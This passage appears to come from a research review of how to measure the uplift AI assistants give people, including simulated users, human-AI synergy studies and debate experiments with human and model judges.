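The ordering assumes that people know how much AI speeds up each task and divide their time to get the most value. METR acknowledges that the order can reverse otherwise, for example if people overestimate how much AI helps them or spend time on it now to learn how to use it.

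Estimates for whole jobs can also be wrong because time savings vary within a single type of work. Tamkin and McCrory put the productivity gain from the Claude chatbot at about 17%. They combined a time saving of 80% per task with types of work that make up about 11% of the economy's total, weighted by wages. METR considers this estimate too high because people probably use Claude for the parts of each type of work where it helps most, and the 80% saving would not apply to the rest.

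Where the tasks came from matters for benchmarks too. A set drawn from work that people did before they had help resembles METR's old tasks. SkillsBench is closer to METR's new tasks, because its maintainers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. METR's inequality does not apply directly to pass rates, but selecting tasks this way is a good reason to expect a smaller gain across a whole job.

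### Measuring uplift with people

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue that researchers should more often run *centaur evaluations*, in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. They expect such tests to steer developers toward systems that help people instead of replacing them. Their project page, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, writes the performance of the team as:

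Y = f(K, L)

With a computation budget K and L minutes of human time, a person working with an assistant achieves f(K, L). The person alone achieves f(0, L), so the person's uplift is f(K, L) − f(0, L). This uplift can change with either budget. For example, an assistant that helps a great deal in the first hour may add nothing for someone who has all day. The case for centaur evaluations still rests mostly on argument, since the project's own evaluations are in preparation.

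Riedl and Weidmann's *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* measured uplift in 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI. GPT-4o raised their performance by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B by 23, a fairly small gap given how much weaker Llama is. Participants with lower ability gained the most.

Studies like this are hard to repeat, because each new model needs new participants and people's skill with AI changes over time. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected a complete novice to gain little from AI at first, but possibly much more after six months of practice. Participants also know whether they have AI, so their expectations can affect the result. The baseline is debatable too, because programmers had automatic code completion long before chatbots.

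Reference models avoid most of these difficulties, and they could complete the 2,400 runs of the crossed design without anyone recruiting or training participants. But using them is worthwhile only if the uplift they show is related to the uplift people would get.

### How models differ from the people they stand in for

A model standing in for a human user may perform better than a real user would. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model told to act as a beginner can remain too competent or drift toward expert behaviour. In *ChatBench* (2025), a model playing the user failed to reproduce human mistakes, so it greatly overestimated how often real users would reach the right answer with an AI system. After the simulator was trained on real conversations, its results across questions correlated with those of real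 users at 0.63 when the AI system was GPT-4o and 0.65 when it was Llama-3.1-8B. But testing the two systems without any user gave correlations of 0.49 and 0.61, so the trained simulator improved the correlation only slightly for Llama.

Choosing a reference model with the same solo score as the target group would not ensure that the measured uplift carries over, because Riedl and Weidmann found that solving problems alone and solving them with AI are separate abilities. People who were better at inferring what others know did better with AI but not alone. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), Riedl and Weidmann's statistical model estimates no benefit from AI for someone with none of this skill, although the interval around that estimate includes a sizeable gain or loss.

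Models also differ from people in how readily they trust an answer. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared models with 50 people from an earlier study. Participants saw the beginning of an AI system's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves.

| Beginning of the answer | People who relied on it | Phi 3.5 | Qwen 7B |
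|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, on college mathematics | 90.1% | 94.8% | 5.2% |
| Hesitant, on law | 7.3% | 69.3% | 0.0% |

If the hesitant advice on law were correct, Phi 3.5 would benefit nearly ten times as often as people would, and Qwen 7B would never benefit. Even the closest model tested differed from people by an average of 22.5 points. Its error on the differences between subjects was 8.3 points, larger than the 4.6-point error from assuming no differences at all. These were open models with at most 72 billion parameters. Stronger models might do better, but an evaluator would have to show that before relying on them.

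People who accept advice may follow only part of it. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) found that most participants in a pension experiment moved their portfolios in the direction the AI recommended, but still gave considerable weight to their first choice and often made changes the AI had not suggested. A reference model that follows a plan exactly would gain more from good advice than these people would, and lose more from bad advice.

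When a person has to ask for help, the uplift also depends on what they ask. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, simulated participants playing the board game Othello named specific squares more often than real participants did, even after being shown examples of human messages. The experimenters therefore replayed real participants' messages in their causal test.

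*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which had participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, also concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for real ones. In both papers the model plays a customer with a request, so the error may be larger or smaller when a model does the work itself.

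Some results with simulated users are more encouraging. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) gave each simulated user a background and a writing style. The simulated users' ratings of assistants had a rank correlation of 0.7 with human judgments, for both mathematics tutoring and document writing. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) suggests testing an assistant with several simulators, since an assistant that does well with all of them is more likely to do well with people. These papers mostly measure how well people like an assistant, not how much their work improves. *StudentSim* (2026) comes closer to what an uplift experiment needs, because it trains simulated students on data from real learners and checks how the simulated students respond to a tutor's guidance.

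### The same help for people and for models

In their debate experiments, Khan and colleagues gave human and model judges the same kinds of help. The judges chose between two answers to a question about a story they could not read. In consultancy, one model that had read the story argued for one of the answers, which was wrong half the time. In debate, two such models argued for opposite answers.

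| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% (+18) | 88% (+28) |
| Models | 48% | 54% (+6) | 76% (+28) |

Debate helped both model and human judges more than consultancy did. The models gained as much as people from debate but 12 points less from consultancy, so debate's advantage over consultancy was 22 points for models and 10 for people. An evaluator who tested only models would therefore have overestimated the advantage for people. The two groups' questions only partly overlapped, which may explain some of the difference. The people were also far from typical users, since the researchers trained 30 judges and kept the best 21.

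Two kinds of help are too few to show whether the assistants that help models more also help people more. Researchers would have to give the same assistants to people and to reference models and compare the uplifts. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a large group of assistants, but *StudentBench* (2026) provides the human data for one. It measured how much 2,383 people learned for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study, with human tutors, 13 AI tutors or no tutoring. Researchers could test the same AI tutors on model students. If the two sets of gains correlated at 0.7, the 95% interval with 13 tutors would run from 0.24 to 0.90, so even this experiment might not show whether a reference model is a good or poor guide to how much AI tutors help people.
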